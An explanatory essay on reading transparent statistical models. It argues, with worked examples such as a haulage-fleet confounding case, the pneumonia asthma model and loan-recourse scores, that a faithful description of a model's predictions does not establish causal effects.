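# Reading a transparent model and finding causes: why a faithful description does not establish a causal effect

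## Background: readable models, observational data and causal effects

A statistical or machine-learning model is transparent if a person can read its whole rule for turning inputs into predictions. For example, a doctor can add up a ten-point risk score by hand, and a loan officer can follow a short decision tree. A model is called a black box if its rule is too complicated to follow or if a company keeps it secret. A model's inputs are called features. The outcome is the event or quantity in the world that the model predicts, such as a patient's death, and is distinct from the prediction itself, such as a 12 percent risk of death.

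Readable models are older than machine learning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions a hand-made points score for offenders from 1928 and hundreds of scores that physicians have written. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) dates interpretable machine learning back to at least 1984, with the decision-tree method CART. Readable models are appealing because anyone can check how the prediction depends on each feature. But the model alone does not support the conclusion that changing a feature would change the outcome, though people who can see exactly how the feature affects the prediction are easily tempted to draw it.

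### Four readable models and what makes a description faithful

A linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, fitted one to records from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

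The average grade in Portuguese was 12.55. A student with that grade gets a predicted maths grade of 10.46, and each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or a prediction. The first question in a lender's tree might be whether the applicant missed a payment last year. If so, the next question is whether the applicant's debts exceed half of their income. The tree predicts default if both answers are yes and repayment otherwise.

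A rule list is a column of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. Rudin gives one for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. Its rules, in order, predict arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three prior offences. If none of these fits, the list predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in American courts that takes in more than 130 factors.

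A generalized additive model keeps the adding-up of a linear regression and replaces the straight lines with curves:

prediction = f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(weight)

Each curve is a shape function, which shows how much each value of one feature adds to the prediction, and the curves together make up the whole model.

A faithful description correctly states what a model computes, whether or not the model is right about the world. It must use the same features as the model, as well as match its outputs. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that approximated COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so an approximation can reproduce most of a score by using race even if the score never uses it. A transparent model avoids this problem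 because the model itself is the description.

Readability is useful because it shows what a model computes, but it adds no information about how the outcome comes about. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticize after-the-fact explanations of black boxes for explaining "the model, not the world". They do not cover transparent models, but the same criticism applies. Zapata Gonzalez (2026) addresses transparent models directly in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, arguing that a fitting procedure picks whatever mapping gives the smallest prediction error, and that this mapping can be legible without being causal.

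### Observational data, interventions and confounders

Most of the difficulty comes from the data. Observational data record things as they happened, without anyone randomly assigning the feature of interest, such as a patient's treatment or a borrower's debt. Hospital records, loan files and school registers are all observational.

An intervention sets a feature to a value from outside. The notation is do(X = x), which means that somebody makes X equal to x, as opposed to noticing that X has that value. A causal effect is the difference in the outcome between two interventions on the same population. In the form that Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, use, with E for the average and Y for the outcome, it is

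E[Y | do(X = b)] − E[Y | do(X = a)]

The average causal effect of changing X from a to b is the average outcome if everyone had X set to b, minus the average outcome if the same people had X set to a. Nobody can set X to both values for the same people at the same time, so establishing a causal effect requires an argument as well as data.

Part of that argument usually takes the form of a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. A missing arrow is an assumption that there is no direct effect, so the missing arrows matter at least as much as the drawn ones. A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome, and it creates an association between them even if neither affects the other. A mediator is a variable that the feature affects and that in turn affects the outcome. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed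 can create an association between them.

Confounding is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a haulage company owns 100 trucks of make A and 100 of make B. Any truck, whatever its make, gets 8 miles per gallon on the highway and 5 in the city. The dispatcher happens to send 80 of the A trucks out on highway routes and only 20 of the B trucks. The A trucks then average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 miles per gallon, and the B trucks 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6. An analyst who knows only the make of each truck will fit this model:

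predicted miles per gallon = 5.6 + 1.8 × (1 if the make is A, otherwise 0)

The model is completely transparent, and no model using only the make could predict better on average. But if the company replaced every truck with make A and kept the routes the same, half the fleet would still drive on the highway and half in the city, and the average would be 6.5. It would also be 6.5 if every truck were make B. The causal effect of the make is therefore zero, and the 1.8 in the formula comes entirely from the route, which is the confounder. If the analyst had recorded the route and included it in the model, the coefficient on the make would have dropped to zero. That fix is obvious here because the example identifies the confounder, which real datasets seldom do.

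Zapata Gonzalez ran a larger version of the same demonstration on a simulated factory. In the simulation, the size of a production batch affects both the number of workers and the energy the batch consumes, but the number of workers has no effect on energy. Every model with access to all the variables, including the readable ones, still gave the number of workers substantial weight. One of these readable models, a generalized additive model, predicted the energy use of new batches with an error of about 0.2 percent. Its error rose to about 10 percent when it was used to estimate how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. Additive models that followed the causal graph stayed at about 0.4 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the causal approach because Zapata Gonzalez supplied the true graph, whereas an analyst with a real factory would have to work one out and could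 get it wrong. But the first model's rise from 0.2 to 10 percent does not depend on that advantage, and an analyst who looked only at predictive accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

### One sentence, three claims

Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, note that prior hospitalization may be a useful predictor in a model that predicts which patients with heart failure will die within five years. Someone who reads such a model might write in a report, "Prior hospitalization raises the risk of death." That sentence can express three different claims.

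The statement that prior hospitalization raises risk may be a claim about the model, meaning that the predicted risk goes up if the entry for prior hospitalization changes from "no" to "yes" and every other entry stays the same. One can check this from the model alone, without patient records. In a linear regression, one looks at the sign of the coefficient. In a tree or a rule list, one runs the same patient through twice, once with each entry. The claim would stay true even if the hospital had entered half its data wrongly.

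It may be a claim about frequency, that patients with a prior hospitalization die more often than patients without one. Supporting this claim requires records of who died, from a sample that represents the population and is large enough to rule out chance. It doesn't require a model or an explanation of the difference. The claim about frequency and the claim about the model are often both true, but one can be true without the other. A coefficient compares patients who are alike on all the other features in the model, while a raw death rate compares patients who may differ in any way. If the model also includes a good measure of how ill each patient is, prior hospitalization may add almost nothing to the prediction even though the death rates differ greatly.

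Or it may be a causal claim that keeping these patients out of hospital would have lowered their chance of dying. Hardly anyone would believe that. As Hernán and colleagues remark, nobody would propose to stop hospitalizing people in order to reduce mortality. Sicker people are more likely both to be hospitalized and to die, so severity of illness is a confounder. Common sense exposes the error here, but readers would miss it with a less familiar feature, such as a laboratory value or the number of credit enquiries in the past year.

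The causal claim needs either a randomized experiment or observational data combined with knowledge of how the system works. Random assignment lets an analyst estimate the average effect of the assignment without knowing much about the causes at work. Without it, someone has to specify which variables affect which, partly by making assumptions that the data cannot check. Hernán and colleagues conclude that a causal estimate from observational data cannot be tested the way a predictive model can, by comparing predictions with new outcomes. No measure of accuracy computed from the same data can replace that test.

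Flaxman and colleagues separate much the same questions: why the model made this prediction, whether the feature helps to predict the outcome, and whether manipulating the feature would change the outcome. Their small test cases include errors in both directions, so a feature's weight in a model is not reliable even for shortlisting causes. A variable that is a result of the outcome can predict it very well, even though changing that variable would not change the outcome. A genuine cause can have almost no weight if its whole effect runs through a mediator that the model also contains.

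*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that divide a prediction among the features, collects examples of these confusions from published applied papers. One is the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". The methods don't support such a claim without strong further assumptions about how the data arose.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

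The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues named the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The first level, seeing, concerns P(y | x), the probability of an outcome among cases where X happens to be x. For example, do students with good grades in Portuguese also do well in maths? The second, doing, concerns P(y | do(x)). For example, would tutoring in Portuguese improve their maths? The third, imagining, concerns what would have happened otherwise in a particular case. For example, would a student who did badly have done better with tutoring at a young age? (The school examples are from Freiesleben and colleagues.) Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning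 With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, insists that we cannot answer questions about doing from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data". An ordinary predictive model, readable or not, provides information only at the level of seeing.

FADO, the method of Flaxman and colleagues, takes a purely observational table and returns an estimated causal effect for every feature. It is still consistent with Pearl's rule, because its network learned from synthetic datasets whose simulator contained the true effects. Its estimates therefore depend on assumptions built into the simulator, where a user is less likely to look for them. Where several causal structures fit a table equally well, even an ideal version of the method would return an average over them, weighted by how common each was in the simulator.

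Statisticians make a related distinction between explanatory and predictive modelling. In explanatory modelling, the fitted function represents a causal mechanism that theory has already proposed, whereas in predictive modelling it only has to capture an association (Shmueli, 2010, *To Explain or to Predict?*). The same regression formula can serve either purpose, so readers cannot tell from the formula alone which one the modeller intended.

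### Who has the problem, and the order of work

Anyone who wants to change something needs a causal claim. A clinician may have a readable score that ranks patients with heart failure by their risk of dying. The score is a good guide to which patients to watch closely, but the clinician cannot use it to tell whether a transplant would serve a given patient better than drugs. A lender can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had $1,000 less debt, but this does not establish that paying off $1,000 would make the applicant more likely to repay. A policy analyst who sees the 0.77 in the school regression may want to fund tutoring in Portuguese because of it. A scientist generally cares about the model only as a way of learning about something else. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast the scientist with the auditor, who inspects a model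 to find out whether it is sound or lawful. The auditor can often stop at claims about the model, and someone who only wants forecasts can stop at frequencies.

An analyst first reads the model and writes down what it computes, including the parts that look absurd, such as the lower risk of death that one well-known pneumonia model gave to patients with asthma. The analyst then separates what changes the prediction from what changes the outcome, without treating accuracy or readability as evidence of a cause. If a feature has a surprising weight, the analyst has to find out why, usually by asking how the data were produced and talking to people who know the setting.

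A causal question is worth stating only after that. The analyst first defines the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate, before choosing any method, then draws a causal graph and checks identification, which means checking whether the assumptions and the available kind of data together determine the effect uniquely. For observational data, a common check is the back-door criterion, a rule for deciding whether a proposed adjustment set, the variables to hold fixed, removes the confounding. If the data contain those variables, the analyst can estimate the effect. If an important confounder went unmeasured, the analyst needs another source of information or has to work out how strong the confounder would have to be to overturn the result. The analyst words the conclusion last, and it should claim no more than the weakest of these steps supports.

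## Reading a transparent model as a description

Coefficients, curves, splits and rules each justify a slightly different kind of statement about what a model computes. Most misreadings of a transparent model begin with a claim slightly stronger than the model's form justifies.

### Coefficients, curves, splits and rules

In a linear regression, a feature's coefficient is the difference in the prediction between two cases that are one unit apart on that feature and alike on every other feature in the model. The coefficient depends on which other features the modeler chose to include, as the make of the truck showed in the haulage example. A coefficient is therefore incomplete without a list of those features. It also needs a unit, since 0.02 per year of age is the same as 0.2 per decade.

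When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as death, the model usually does its adding on the log-odds scale. The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A generalized additive model then has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where the x's are the features, the f's are their shape functions and β₀ is a baseline. Logistic regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line.

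*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a model that predicts whether a patient admitted with pneumonia will die in hospital. The researchers shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. Positive values therefore raise the prediction from the baseline, and negative values lower it. The age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at age 82 and +0.35 at 86.

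To turn these scores into a probability, start from a baseline death rate of about 10 percent, which is a log-odds of −2.197. For an 86-year-old whose other features all contribute zero,

score = −2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847

probability = 1 / (1 + e^1.847) = 0.136

The predicted risk is 13.6 percent. For a patient under 50 with the same other features, the score is −2.467 and the risk is 7.8 percent. The 0.35 multiplies the odds by e^0.35, or about 1.42, whatever the patient's other features are, so the change in percentage points depends on the risk before it is added. If the other features had already brought the risk to 50 percent, adding 0.35 would raise it to 58.7 percent.

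Log-odds are easy to misread. A second model in the same paper predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient, the six largest contributions come from drugs and add up to 1.54. Caruana and colleagues write that these terms triple the odds, but adding 1.54 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^1.54, or about 4.7.

A reader of a curve also needs to know which values the data cover. In the pneumonia records, 91 percent of patients have a heart rate recorded as zero, which means the rate was normal or never measured, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The curve still has a value at 80. Reporting that value would describe the model faithfully, but no patient's measurement supports it.

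Some additive models also contain terms for pairs of features, which one can draw as heat maps. The pneumonia model has ten. In the one for age and cancer, risk is highest for the youngest cancer patients and declines for those who develop cancer later, while among patients without cancer it rises with age. Anyone comparing a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old who both have cancer has to add this term to the age curve. How much of a feature's contribution goes into its own curve and how much into its pair terms is partly a convention, because for any function h,

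f₁(x₁) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [f₁₂(x₁, x₂) − h(x₁)]

The two sides give every patient the same prediction but draw different age curves. Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023) discuss this in *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction*, which uses explainable boosting machines, additive models that build each curve from many small decision trees. A "purification" step during fitting settles the division by assigning everything that depends on one feature alone to that feature's own curve.

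A split in a decision tree applies only to the cases that reach it. The lender's tree from the previous section checks debt only for applicants who missed a payment last year. Among those applicants, the prediction changes from repayment to default once debts exceed half of income. An applicant just under that threshold gets the same prediction as one with no debt. "The model penalizes high debt" is therefore not a faithful description, because it leaves out both the missed payment and the threshold.

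Reading a rule also requires knowing how the model combines it with the others. In a rule list, each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule covers. Other systems keep an unordered set of rules and combine all the rules that match a case. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one such system, built from pneumonia records. One of its rules predicts low risk for a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5, and another predicts high risk for a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60. A 20-year-old can satisfy both. The program then adds up the strengths of the matching rules on each side and predicts the side with the larger total, so a single rule is evidence about the prediction but may not determine it.

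The label "low risk" also depended on how the modellers weighted errors. They penalized the program more for labelling as low risk a patient who then died than for the opposite mistake. With equal penalties, the chosen rules labelled 98.9 percent of the test patients low risk. With a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, a different set of rules labelled 34.9 percent low risk, and about 1 percent of those patients died.

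### The pneumonia model

The pneumonia records come from a mid-1990s project called Cost-Effective HealthCare, whose purpose was to find out which patients doctors could safely treat at home. The records cover 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, with 46 features for each patient, such as age, other diseases, vital signs, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86 percent) died.

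The project tried many kinds of model, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But a less accurate program that learned readable rules had found that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The team reasoned that the networks must have picked up the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see, and decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. It used logistic regression instead. That model had also linked asthma to lower risk, but the team could see the weight for asthma and change it.

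Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted additive models to the same patients, training on 9,847 and testing on 4,352. The AUC was 0.857 for the additive model with pair terms, 0.854 for the one without them, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but on these data at least, the additive models were readable without being less accurate than the random forest.

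The new model also gave patients with asthma a lower risk, and its curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too. The original project's researchers had not noticed the last two patterns. This is a good argument for readable models, since the patterns had been in the data for twenty years and someone found them by looking at the graphs.

Caruana and colleagues write that their models explain their own predictions accurately but "are still based on correlation", although their intelligibility makes it tempting to interpret them causally. Adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the graphs of correlated features. They also decline to say whether details such as a jump in the age curve come from overfitting, from other variables (measured or not) or from something real, such as retirement.

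### Risk in hospital and risk at home

According to the 2015 paper, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and that care was effective enough to lower their risk of death. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) describes how the team got this explanation. They asked the doctors at the next project meeting, who thought it over and said that the patients "probably" went directly to the hospital or to intensive care. The doctors added that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. These explanations are plausible expert opinion from people who knew how hospitals worked, but neither account reports checking them against treatment records.

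If the doctors were right, asthma affects survival in at least three ways. It makes pneumonia more dangerous for the lungs, brings patients to a doctor earlier, and leads hospitals to treat them more aggressively. In that case, treatment mediates part of asthma's effect on survival. None of the 46 features records treatment after admission, so the asthma term combines all three effects into one number, which is negative.

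As a description of these hospitals, the number may be perfectly correct. Caruana points out that it would suit an insurer who wants to forecast deaths and set money aside, because the insurer expects hospitals to go on treating patients with asthma as before. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone is in a different position. Sending the patient home removes the aggressive treatment, leaves the damage to the lungs, and may leave some of the benefit of having come early. The doctor needs to know

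P(death | this patient's features, do(treat at home))

whereas the model estimates P(death | this patient's features) among people who were all in hospital.

Suppose, for example, that 6 percent of admitted patients with asthma die, compared with 11 percent of other admitted patients. A good model will predict those rates. If 20 percent of the patients with asthma would die at home, sending them home would more than triple their death rate. If only 5 percent would die at home, sending them home would be sensible. The hospital records, and therefore the model, would be the same in both cases.

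The original researchers recognized this problem. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) state that using the predictions for admission decisions requires assuming that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had made the same assumption two years earlier. The assumption probably fails for patients with asthma. Cooper and colleagues explain that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, which would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

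More hospital records would not have helped. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If the staff follow the policy strictly, the records will contain no patients with those conditions who didn't get aspirin, so no model can learn from them what the risk would have been without it.

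The follow-up study *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used better data, from 2,287 patients at five institutions, some treated in hospital and some at home. It also changed the outcome to a "dire outcome", defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or an initial admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, respiratory or cardiac arrest, or shock. A patient who was admitted to intensive care with respiratory failure and survived now counted as having a bad outcome, so effective treatment could no longer make that patient appear low-risk. This only partly fixes the asthma problem, because a patient whom doctors put in intensive care as a precaution, and who therefore never developed respiratory failure, would still count as having a good outcome. Doctors had also decided who went home, presumably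 keeping the sicker patients in hospital, so a plain comparison of home and hospital patients would be confounded.

### Deleting or redrawing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert repair the model by deleting the asthma term, which sets its contribution to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Either change removes the obvious danger, because asthma no longer lowers a patient's predicted risk. The repair takes a few seconds in an additive model but would be much harder in a neural network.

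But the repair does not supply the missing estimate. With the term at zero, a patient with asthma gets the same predicted risk as an otherwise identical patient without it. Nobody has estimated that the two would be equally safe at home, and the doctors believed that they would not be. An expert who raises the term above zero must decide how far. Starting from a risk of 10 percent, a value of +0.1 gives 10.9 percent and a value of +1 gives 23 percent, a difference that could easily decide whether the patient goes home. The hospital records give no basis for choosing between these values, so the choice is a medical judgement. It may be a good one, and using it is surely better than sending these patients home because of the old value, but the edited model then partly reflects what the expert believes.

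A larger difficulty is that experts only repair what looks wrong. The asthma term attracted attention because its sign was wrong, but an error in size alone is much harder to see. Every other curve in the model also describes risk under hospital treatment. Suppose a symptom is very dangerous at home and hospitals treat it well, though not perfectly. The model would give it a small positive weight. A doctor looking at the graph would see that the symptom raises risk, as it should, and move on, although the weight is far too small for deciding whom to send home.

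The 1990s team had considered other fixes, including dropping the asthma feature and retraining. The list of features in the 1997 study shows why this can fail. It contains ten yes-or-no disease conditions, one of which is asthma, and then the number of those conditions that the patient has. If that count is accurate,

asthma = number of conditions − sum of the other nine conditions

Suppose a logistic regression gives asthma a weight of −0.3 (an invented number). If the asthma column is deleted, adding −0.3 to the weight on the count of conditions and +0.3 to the weight on each of the other nine conditions gives every patient the same prediction as before, with no asthma term to arouse suspicion. In datasets where asthma can't be calculated exactly from the other columns, correlated features such as wheezing could still carry part of the signal. Caruana advises keeping variables like asthma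 in the data and editing the model afterwards.

### Accurate predictions that lead to harm

The pneumonia team never used the asthma rule on patients. But doctors do use accurate predictions to decide treatment, and in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when this does harm. Their main example is hypothetical. A cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. It then treats only patients with good predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients whom it helped.

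These numbers, also invented, illustrate what happens to the model's accuracy. In this example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60 would survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 would survive with it and 20 without.

| | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
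| After, only slow-growing treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, yet the AUC goes up, so anyone monitoring the model by its AUC would conclude that it had improved. The model has only one feature and anyone can understand it completely, but that does not prevent the harm. The description "fast-growing tumours lower the predicted survival" is faithful to the model both before and after, but it does not show who benefits from radiotherapy.

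Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after people start using it. They prove that a model can be both. They chose a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and an old policy that treated either everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, so one should not apply the results to them directly. But the counterexample is enough to show that good accuracy after deployment does not guarantee that the deployment is safe.

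In the same setting, a falling AUC is no more informative on its own. In the asthma example above, 20 percent of patients with asthma would die at home. The old policy admitted everybody, and the new one sends home the patients with asthma, whose predicted risk was 6 percent. They now die more often than the others, so the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order and its AUC drops. Monitoring would catch this error only after the deaths. A beneficial model can also look worse after deployment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. The staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure never falls, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

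Another common check is calibration: of the patients given a 40 percent chance of survival, for example, 40 percent should survive. In the radiotherapy example, this check would show a change, since only 20 percent of the fast group now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if the new policy changed no one's treatment, or changed it only where the treatment made no difference. A model that improves treatment must therefore lose its calibration too.

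Retraining a model on the new records can make matters worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10 percent. A model predicts 9 percent survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They do not get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0 percent survival for the next such patients.

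Randomizing the use of a model is the most direct way to find out whether using it helps. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues suggested a trial that would give the pneumonia model to some clinicians but not others, and compare how their patients fared. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend much the same thing today, as do Balcarcel and colleagues. Such a trial measures the effect of using the model, which is usually what a hospital wants to know, but not the effect of any one feature.

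### Equally accurate models with different readings

So far we have considered one model, which has one correct description. But the same records usually support many models that predict about equally well, and the descriptions of those models can disagree.

The disease count in the pneumonia data is an extreme case. Because the count equals the sum of the ten conditions, one can add 0.5 to the weight of every condition and subtract 0.5 from the weight of the count without changing any prediction. The invented weight of −0.3 on asthma becomes +0.2, so asthma now looks dangerous instead of protective, even though the function is the same. The contradiction comes from reading the asthma weight with "every other feature fixed". A patient cannot acquire asthma while the number of conditions stays the same, unless another disease goes away. If the count rises by one, as it should, the total change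 is −0.3 in both versions. A careful reader therefore changes all the entries that depend on each other and reports the total.

More often the models really are different functions, and a variable that is important in one accurate model may be unimportant in another. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) therefore propose reporting model class reliance, the range from the lowest to the highest importance a variable has among all the well-performing models of a given kind. If the lowest value is near zero, some good model can do almost entirely without the variable, whereas a high value means that every good model of that kind relies on it. That is a much stronger finding than one model's weight, but it is still about prediction, since all the good models might rely on a variable because it stands in for a confounder that nobody recorded.

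The 1997 pneumonia study shows that models can use different variables and still predict about equally well. Cooper and colleagues compared eight models, including a logistic regression, a set of rules and a neural network. They had each model pick out a given share of patients as likely survivors, from 10 to 60 percent, and counted how many of those patients died. The error rates of all eight were within one percentage point of each other. The number of variables in a model ranged from 6 to 46. Two of the models used no chest X-ray findings, and one left out age. Someone who read only those models might report that X-rays or age did not matter in pneumonia.

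One percentage point is not negligible when the error rates are only a few percent, so some of these models may really have been better than others. The data could not show whether they were. Cooper and colleagues calculated that reliably distinguishing logistic regression from the other models would require between about 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients, depending on the comparison.

Automatic variable selection adds to the problem. The lasso is a form of linear regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which drives many of them to exactly zero and leaves a short, readable model. If two features are nearly identical, putting a weight of 1 on either of them, or 0.5 on both, gives almost the same predictions and the same penalty. Which feature stays then depends on chance variation in the sample, so a different random half of the same patients may well produce a different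 list of features, though the accuracy would hardly change. A feature with a zero coefficient may still be connected with the outcome, because the zero means only that the feature added too little to what the selected features already supplied.

If the modeller keeps all the correlated features, their importance may be spread thinly among them. Van Ness and colleagues give the example of height, weight and body mass index, which often appear together in health records. Each can look minor because the model divides their shared contribution to the prediction among them. To avoid this, they ran a selection step on 1,590 features, using small trees and a lasso, before fitting the boosting machine. This makes the final graphs easier to read, but readers then need to know which features were candidates, because a feature with no graph may have been dropped in favour of a near copy.

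### Confidence bands for shape functions

Many plots of shape functions show a band around the curve, and a narrow band looks like evidence that the curve is right. Caruana and colleagues computed their bands by refitting the pneumonia model on 100 resampled versions of the data and marking one standard deviation on each side of the curve. Resampling is slow for large models, and little theory justified it for explainable boosting machines.

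Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) offer a faster method, with proofs, in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*. An ordinary boosting machine adds each new tree to the sum of the earlier ones. They instead take a running average of the trees, and show that with enough data the error in each curve is approximately normally distributed. They can therefore calculate a confidence interval directly at each point of each curve, in a time that does not grow with the number of cases. Their proof assumes that the outcome is a sum of one curve per feature plus independent noise that averages to zero.

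They also state that the intervals estimate how much the result would vary if someone collected a new dataset and retrained the model. This sampling error shrinks as the data grow. In their theory, the width of an interval falls with the cube root of the number of cases, so eight times as much data halves the width.

More data from the same source does not reduce confounding, because the new data are confounded in the same way. If the haulage company had 200,000 trucks rather than 200 and the same dispatching habits, the interval around the 1.8 miles per gallon for make A would be extremely narrow, but the effect of replacing every truck with make A would still be zero. A narrow band around the asthma term would give good reason to expect a similar term from the next 14,199 inpatients, provided hospitals kept sending people with asthma to intensive care.

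## Separating causes of the prediction from causes of the outcome

A model's inputs cause its predictions. If someone changes one input and nothing else, any difference in the prediction must come from that change. An explanation of a model can therefore correctly identify what causes the prediction without showing what causes the outcome.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use two variables for each feature. One is the real property, such as having a savings account, and the other is the value that goes into the algorithm. They normally agree, but anyone with access to the algorithm can enter whatever they like. The effect of the entry on the prediction is

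E[prediction | do(entry = yes)] − E[prediction | do(entry = no)]

An analyst can run the model to compute exactly how changing the input value for a property affects the prediction, without knowing how the real properties affect one another. The effect of the property on the outcome has the same form, but the analyst cannot compute it by running the model.

### A score that rewards savings accounts

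Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers (the numbers are invented). Half of them were thrifty. Of the thrifty borrowers, 95 percent repaid and 80 percent had a savings account. Of the others, 75 percent repaid and 20 percent had an account. The lender knows who had an account but not who was thrifty.

| | Thrifty | Not thrifty | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account | 400 | 100 | 455 of 500 (91%) |
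| No savings account | 100 | 400 | 395 of 500 (79%) |

The lender fits a score that predicts the percentage chance of repayment, and approves anyone who scores at least 88:

score = 79 + 12 × (1 if the applicant has a savings account, otherwise 0)

A rejected applicant who then opens an account with ten dollars scores 91 and gets the loan. The applicant's chance of repaying does not change, because in this example it depends only on thrift. If the applicant instead becomes thriftier without opening an account, the chance of repaying goes up but the score stays at 79.

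Having a savings account may well help people repay, for instance by giving them money to draw on in a bad month. But the account could add the same 12 points whether savers repay more because they are thrifty, because they have that money, or both, so you can't tell from the score whether the account itself helps.

### Advice to rejected applicants

The lender could tell a rejected applicant, "You would have been approved if you had had a savings account." This is a counterfactual explanation, usually produced by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's entries that reverses the model's decision. It describes the model accurately, but it can mislead people who treat it as advice on how to get a better decision next time, which researchers call recourse.

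One problem is that real actions rarely change a single entry. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives a total of 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000. According to a counterfactual explanation, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 to reach the required $225,000. But suppose that people in this situation save 30 percent of their salary. Then $22,500 of the applicant's balance comes from salary and $2,500 from elsewhere. If the salary rises to $85,000 and the other $2,500 stays the same, the balance rises to 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000. The total is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

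Ignoring such links can also produce advice that fails. In another of their examples, a model predicts the yield of a rice paddy from altitude, temperature and other conditions. A farmer who moves the paddy uphill because the model associates altitude with higher yield also makes it colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the recommended features is generally guaranteed to produce the recommended values only if those features affect no other feature in the model.

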